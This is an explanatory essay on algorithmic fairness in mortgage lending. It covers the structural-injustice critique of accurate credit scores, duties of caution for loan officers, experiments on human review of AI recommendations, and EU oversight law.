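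This is a good reply to the objection that scores are unfair just because they are statistical. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) raise a different objection that applies even when the score is accurate.

### Four mortgage applicants

In their example, a US mortgage company uses machine learning to estimate each applicant's risk of default. The law forbids it to base decisions on race or gender, and it complies. The predictions are accurate, and applicants with the same risk get the same decision. Suppose that four applicants each have a 25% chance of default, and the company refuses anyone at 20% or above:

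- A is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could not find reliable, affordable childcare.
- B and C are a couple in a district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. Lenders once *redlined* it, which means that they refused loans there because of the residents' race.
- D is an equally risky applicant whom social injustice has not disadvantaged, or not to the same degree.

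The company refuses all four. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this treats A, B and C unjustly, because *structural injustice* explains their risk. Structural injustice is disadvantage that a society's institutions and practices systematically impose on some groups.

They draw the situation as a causal diagram. Arrows run from structural injustice to both the information on an application, such as a zip code, and the applicant's real risk of default. The information goes into the model, which predicts that risk. Structural injustice is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate. The zip code predicts default largely because the same injustice shaped both where people live and how much money they have.

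The model does not include this common cause and can be accurate without it. Zip codes will keep predicting default as long as the injustice continues, but would stop if society became fairer. A lender that checks only whether its predictions come true will therefore find nothing wrong with the model.

The paper's moral premise is the *Like Cases Maxim*, the principle that similar cases should be treated similarly and different cases differently. The company satisfies it if applicants' similarity depends only on their risk. If the reason for the risk also matters, the company has treated different cases alike.

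### Hiding race and gender

A common proposal is to keep race, gender and other protected features out of the model. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach trace the idea to Justice John Marshall Harlan's 1896 dissent from a Supreme Court decision upholding racial segregation, in which he called the US constitution "color-blind". They raise three objections to the proposal.

The first is that it does not work, because other information stands in for what the lender has removed. Even a neighborhood's average temperature can stand in for race. Redlined areas tend to have more pavement and fewer trees, so they are hotter, and a model could learn to associate heat with default without any data on race.

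They also object to the goal, because treating everyone identically when some people start with an unfair disadvantage tends to preserve that disadvantage. It can also be insulting, since it implies that the disadvantage is not real.

Their main objection is that hiding these features also hides their effects. If the lender has no data on race, nobody can easily tell how much race is affecting its decisions, or which applicants are in similar positions once we take injustice into account. This is persuasive even for people who think race should never affect a loan, because they need the data to check that it does not. But it is a better argument for collecting the data than for putting it into the model, since a lender could record race separately and use it only to examine the results.

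### Formal measures of fairness

Computer scientists know that hiding features is not enough, and they have proposed many mathematical tests. Some require equal error rates or equal approval rates across groups. Others check whether a decision would have changed if the applicant's race had been different. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think these tests are improvements but argue that each relies on a judgment about who counts as similar, which mathematics cannot provide.

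The clearest example is a condition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 to express the Like Cases Maxim. The designer gives each pair of people a distance between 0 and 1, and their chances of each outcome may differ by no more than that distance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Someone has to decide how far apart A and D are, because the condition doesn't set that distance. It is zero if only risk matters and larger if A's lack of childcare also matters.

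The condition also captures only half of the maxim. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach read it as requiring outcomes to differ as much as people do, but it only limits how much outcomes can differ for a given difference between people. A lender that refuses everybody therefore satisfies it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach criticize the mortgage company for treating different people the same, which the condition allows.

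Comparing groups raises similar problems. A model that adds a penalty for being Black to a penalty for being a woman may misrepresent Black women, whose disadvantages need not be the sum of those faced by Black people and by women. For example, economic pressure to take domestic work might give Black women higher employment rates than both white women and Black men, yet they could still be at a disadvantage when they apply for a loan. Using smaller groups helps, but equal treatment may still have unequal effects. If a lender refuses a Black woman and a white woman in similar positions, the refusal may harm the Black woman more because of the other obstacles she faces. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

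### Is risk the only relevant similarity?

The lender could accept all this and still insist that only risk matters. It loses the same amount whatever causes a default, and it did not create A's childcare problem. A could also lose the house if she cannot repay the loan.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach can answer that this is a moral position too. The maxim leaves open which similarities count, so a lender that picks risk needs to defend that choice. They add that private companies have duties of justice, and that past racist lending is one reason some applicants are riskier today.

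This shows that the lender's view is not neutral, but it does not prove the view wrong. The maxim does not settle which view is right. The argument also needs the principle that a just procedure must help to repair background injustice. A critic could reply that repair is the government's job and that taxpayers should fund it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach concede that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing algorithms.

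The threshold formula can accommodate part of Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's argument. The lender's 20% cutoff makes sense if a bad loan is four times as bad as a mistaken refusal, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.2. Suppose a mistaken refusal does twice as much harm to B as to D, because B has fewer other ways to get a home. B's cutoff is then 2/(2 + 4), or about 33%, so at a 25% risk the lender should approve B and refuse D. This requires no moral principle beyond counting the harm to applicants. But it reflects only what the refusal will do to B, and they think past injustice matters as well.

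### Two uses of causal analysis

Both papers argue that a frequency is not enough to decide how to treat a person, and both use causal analysis to supply what is missing. In the legal paper, causal analysis helps the court find the right probability to compare with its threshold, so a better prediction could solve the court's problem. In the mortgage paper, a better prediction could not solve the lender's problem. The lender may already have the right probability, and causal analysis shows why the applicant is risky.

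Thomson counts a later crash as proper evidence against Red Cab if drunkenness explains both that crash and the accident. But when structural injustice explains both a zip code and a risk of default, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach treat the common cause as a reason not to rely on the score alone.

Loi and colleagues offer a test that falls between these positions, which asks whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. If not, people should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict someone. Camera footage of a crime passes the test because it would be equally informative in a just society. A zip code used as evidence of credit risk fails because its predictive power comes from segregation and unequal access to wealth. Evidence that fails the test can still strengthen the case for helping people, for example by supporting a decision to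 direct preventive health care to districts where injustice has made people ill.

Their test would probably demand less of the lender than Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do. It counts against using B and C's zip code, but A's interrupted income would presumably predict default in a just society too, even though fewer mothers would be in that position. Loi and colleagues accept that if diabetes makes a scarce drug less effective, an algorithm may consider the disease when allocating the drug, even if injustice made the patient more likely to have it. By the same reasoning, the lender could count A's employment gaps against her and treat her like D.

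## Caution and human oversight of algorithmic decisions

Even when a lender's model is accurate, someone has to read the score of the single mother in the mortgage example and decide whether to approve her application, refuse it or do something else. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this person has duties about what to believe as well as what to do.

### Doxastic negligence

Suppose software rates a loan applicant as high risk, and a loan officer concludes from this alone that the company should refuse her. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call this *doxastic* (belief-related) *negligence*, which means forming a belief about how to treat someone purely from an algorithm's output, without further deliberation. Even if the score is accurate, the officer is wrong to assume that it settles whether to refuse her.

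A belief can be negligent even when it is correct, just as a driver who crosses a junction without looking is careless even if the road is clear. Even if refusal is the right decision, the officer still hasn't considered whether the model obscures something relevant to justice, whether it treats like cases alike, or whether there is more to find out about the applicant.

Some philosophers would explain the fault through *moral encroachment*, the view that what a person knows depends partly on the moral stakes. On this view, a score might be enough for the officer to know that someone is a bad risk when little depends on it, but not when a mistake would deepen an injustice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach are sympathetic to the view, but their argument requires only the principle that people who face a high-stakes decision with incomplete information should find out more before acting. Someone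 who rejects moral encroachment can accept this principle. For example, a nurse may know that a patient has no allergies and still have a duty to check the chart before a dangerous injection.

### Three questions for a loan officer

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call their proposal *Caution about Outputs*. They argue that people who use algorithms should work with data that reveals as much as possible about the effects of structural injustice, and should be cautious about basing decisions on the output. US law already lets decision-makers consider features such as race in a few narrow situations, and their proposal would significantly expand these exceptions where algorithms are involved.

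For the second part, they suggest questions that an officer should ask before acting on a high-risk score:

1. **What options are there?** The officer might offer a different rate or different conditions, or direct the applicant to social services. A model trained on past loans may have no data on how such changes would affect her chance of repaying, so the officer has to think about what is causing the risk.
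2. **What is at stake for the applicant?** The same refusal can harm one person much more than another. If the officer is reasonably certain that injustice makes an applicant relevantly different from others with the same score, she should get a more lenient rate.
3. **How far can the officer's own judgment be trusted?** Officers may have biases that stop them from seeing what justice requires. They may also be unsure how much their evidence shows, and may have to hold off forming any belief about the applicant.

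Officers often cannot tell how far injustice has disadvantaged an applicant. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that the officer should then suspend belief and follow a blanket rule of giving the applicant the benefit of the doubt, which is meant to counteract unjust assumptions about "people like" her. Meanwhile, the officer should look for more information, weighing its value against harms such as the loss of privacy.

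The rule helps the applicant only if the loan is good for her. If she is likely to default, easier terms may help her more than a simple approval.

### When finding out more is a duty

Lee-Stronach had already studied when people ought to gather information, in work unrelated to algorithms. In 2014, the philosopher Holly Smith argued that *deontological* theories, which hold that some duties do not depend on producing the best results, cannot explain the duty to gather information. Lee-Stronach calls this objection the Problem of Ignorance, also the title of his 2020 article, and replies to it in the fourth chapter of his dissertation.

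Lee-Stronach gives the example of a doctor whose patient has a life-threatening condition. Drug A will cure the patient if she is receptive to it, but will otherwise increase her pain. Drug B only relieves her pain. A free and harmless test would show whether she is receptive, so the doctor should obviously run it.

Lee-Stronach reports Smith's argument that a deontologist could explain in two ways why a doctor should run a test. The first is a separate duty to gather information, but this is too crude, because inquiry is sometimes useless or too burdensome. The second is that the test helps the doctor carry out the duty to treat the patient.

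Smith objects that fulfilling a duty you have created for yourself has no positive moral value, although violating it has negative value. Otherwise we should take on heavier and heavier duties, such as promising to look after someone's children instead of their goldfish. In Smith's view, the test creates such a duty by showing the doctor which drug to give. The most moral value the doctor can achieve is therefore zero, with or without the test. If people have a duty to inquire only when they believe that inquiring will achieve more value, the doctor has no duty to run the test.

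Lee-Stronach accepts the scoring for the sake of argument but rejects the condition about belief. The doctor need not believe that the test will lead to a better result, only that it improves the odds. If the right drug counts as 0 and the wrong one as −1, and the patient is about equally likely to be receptive or not, either drug has an expected value of about −0.5. A test that is 99% accurate raises this to about −0.01, so the doctor should run it.

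Smith's argument is about people with false beliefs or no relevant beliefs. Lee-Stronach replies that the test can improve the odds even for a doctor with no relevant beliefs, because the doctor can still be roughly as confident of one possibility as of the other. A range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6, can represent this state of mind, and the test improves the doctor's prospects across the whole range. Lee-Stronach concedes that evidence has much less effect when the range is very wide.

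A deontologist might also object that this approach values inquiry only for its results, even though checking is partly a way of showing respect for the patient. Lee-Stronach responds by giving inquiry extra value of its own when it is done out of respect.

### What an inquiry is worth to a lender

Lee-Stronach does not apply this method to loans, but invented figures can illustrate how it would work. Suppose that approving a loan is worth +10 if the applicant repays and −20 if not, and that refusing is worth 0. With a 0.7 chance of repayment, approving now has an expected value of 1 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). An officer who could find out for certain would approve only if the applicant was going to repay, which raises the expected value to 7 (0.7 × 10). Inquiry is therefore worth at most the difference, 6.

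| Chance of repayment | Value of approving now | Value of deciding with full knowledge | Most that inquiry can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

Real inquiries are worth less, because nobody can know for certain who will repay. Suppose a check gives the right answer 80% of the time, both for people who will repay and for people who won't. For the applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying, the check is worth 3.4. For an applicant at 0.99, it is worth nothing, because the officer should approve the loan even if the applicant fails the check.

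Information is valuable here only if it could change the decision. This is a problem in the mortgage case, because learning that a mother's employment gaps came from a lack of childcare may not change her chance of repaying. Suppose this chance is 0.65. Approving is then worth −0.5, so the officer refuses, whatever caused the gaps. But if refusing someone whose risk comes from injustice counts as −2, the officer should approve her, and the cause becomes worth discovering. The officer can therefore calculate when to inquire only after someone has decided how much injustice matters.

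### The worry about paralysis

A duty of caution might apply to nearly all decisions, because structural injustice affects so many of them, and institutions would then struggle to decide anything. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that avoiding injustice on a massive scale matters far more than efficiency. They add that people's biases are more likely to support existing injustice than to oppose it, so quick decisions will tend to preserve it.

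This reply overlooks that delay can harm applicants as well as lenders. While an officer deliberates, the seller may accept another buyer. A better answer is to inquire only when the likely benefit outweighs the drawbacks, including any harm to the applicant. The officer could then approve the applicant at 0.99 immediately and spend the time on harder cases.

A related worry is that waiting is itself a decision and usually leaves an unjust situation as it is. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that an officer can suspend belief and still act. A lender could change its rules to approve more loans for disadvantaged groups, or at least treat refusals as highly revisable. The second suggestion is more practical, since a lender can reopen a refusal more easily than take back a mortgage.

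### Do human reviewers correct the errors?

If people's biases tend to support existing injustice, this is also a reason not to rely on people to correct an algorithm. Asking officers to question their own judgment may not help much, because biased officers may not notice their bias.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found a more complicated pattern. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "generic" program, which used gender and nationality, favoring men and Germans, or from a "fair" program, which ignored both.

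Professionals working alone favored women and Germans, so their gender bias did not fit the premise. With the generic program, they discriminated against women instead. They were as likely to follow it as the fair program, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Even a clearly higher grade from the software raised an applicant's chance of selection to only about 55%. The professionals often overruled both programs, but they overruled the discriminatory one no more often than the fair one.

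The fair program reduced gender bias by leaving out gender and nationality, the approach that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach criticize. This is some evidence that hiding such features can help, although the experiment did not test whether doing so addresses past injustice.

*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 people reviewed decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. The reviewers' political preferences affected the kinds of mistakes they made. Clearer instructions and incentives for accuracy helped, but the reviewers still made more errors than the algorithm.

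People may also be less willing to correct a machine when it is too harsh. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the right mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI.

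When the student deserved an 8 but had been given a 5, the teachers' own marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and by 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the error was 22% larger with the AI label. The label made no significant difference when the given mark was too high. Although grading differs from lending, an unduly low mark resembles a wrongly refused loan, the kind of error that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach most want people to catch.

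Evidence from lending is more encouraging. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese company had approved for small businesses. The officers saw an AI's recommendation, interviewed each applicant online for about half an hour, and then made the final decision. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI.

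Officers added more value when they recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help. They added less when they came from the borrower's hometown or were likely to be tired. Officers reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. The study measures the lender's profit, not fairness. It has no data on rejected applicants, so it cannot show whether the interviews prevented wrongful refusals.

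A separate field experiment did look at wrongful refusals. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University explains that loan officers improved on an accurate model mainly by correcting it when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing those reasons didn't make officers disagree with the model much more often, but it made their disagreements more useful. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant increase in bad loans, though disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

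These results support caution about particular cases more than general suspicion of algorithms. They also suggest that telling people to deliberate is not enough. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which requiring physicians to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports, and they corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort. A lender that makes officers write a long justification for every override may therefore get fewer overrides, including the ones it needs.

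### Does the person deliberating have to be human?

In a footnote, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach assume that only humans can do this moral deliberation, at least until there is trustworthy artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities) that shares our values. In 2021, they called this a "still distant prospect". AI's abilities have advanced so much since then that, on ability alone, "distant" is hard to defend in late 2026. Their argument fits credit-scoring models, which, unlike current language models, cannot suggest another kind of loan or ask an applicant about childcare.

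Their condition requires more than ability, though. A model may reason well about a loan in conversation and still be unreliable over thousands of decisions, and methods for checking a model's values are still imperfect. The 2026 experiments weaken the case for human review as a way to catch errors, but they don't show that software should decide how much past injustice matters. Researchers could count the teachers' errors because they had fixed the correct mark in advance, but no such answer exists for the mortgage applicants.

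Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved, however capable AI becomes. *Better together*, an article on European law, points out that AI systems cannot be liable for what they do, whereas a human overseer can answer for a decision.

### What European law requires

Two European laws require some *human oversight*, meaning that a person can check, question or override an algorithm's output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and override that output.

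These duties do not apply to lenders yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers companies that use the systems as well as those that develop them. The start date for high-risk AI built into products is August 2, 2028.

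Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

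In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. This comes close to a legal rule against doxastic negligence, since a lender cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee relay the score. Article 14's warning about overreliance serves a similar purpose.

Both laws require less than Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do. An officer could review each of the four mortgage applications, confirm that the scores were accurate and refuse every applicant, and the lender would probably have met its oversight duties. Neither article requires the officer to look for other loan terms, find out why an applicant is risky or give her the benefit of the doubt. The GDPR also restricts the use of data about race and ethnic origin, which makes it harder to collect the information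 that Caution about Outputs requires.

Article 14 might go further in one respect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that oversight must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so overseers would still have more to check when a score is accurate. But it is unclear whether they must accept the developer's interpretation of fairness. If they must, a loan officer could correct a wrong score but could not challenge the assumption that applicants with the same risk are alike.
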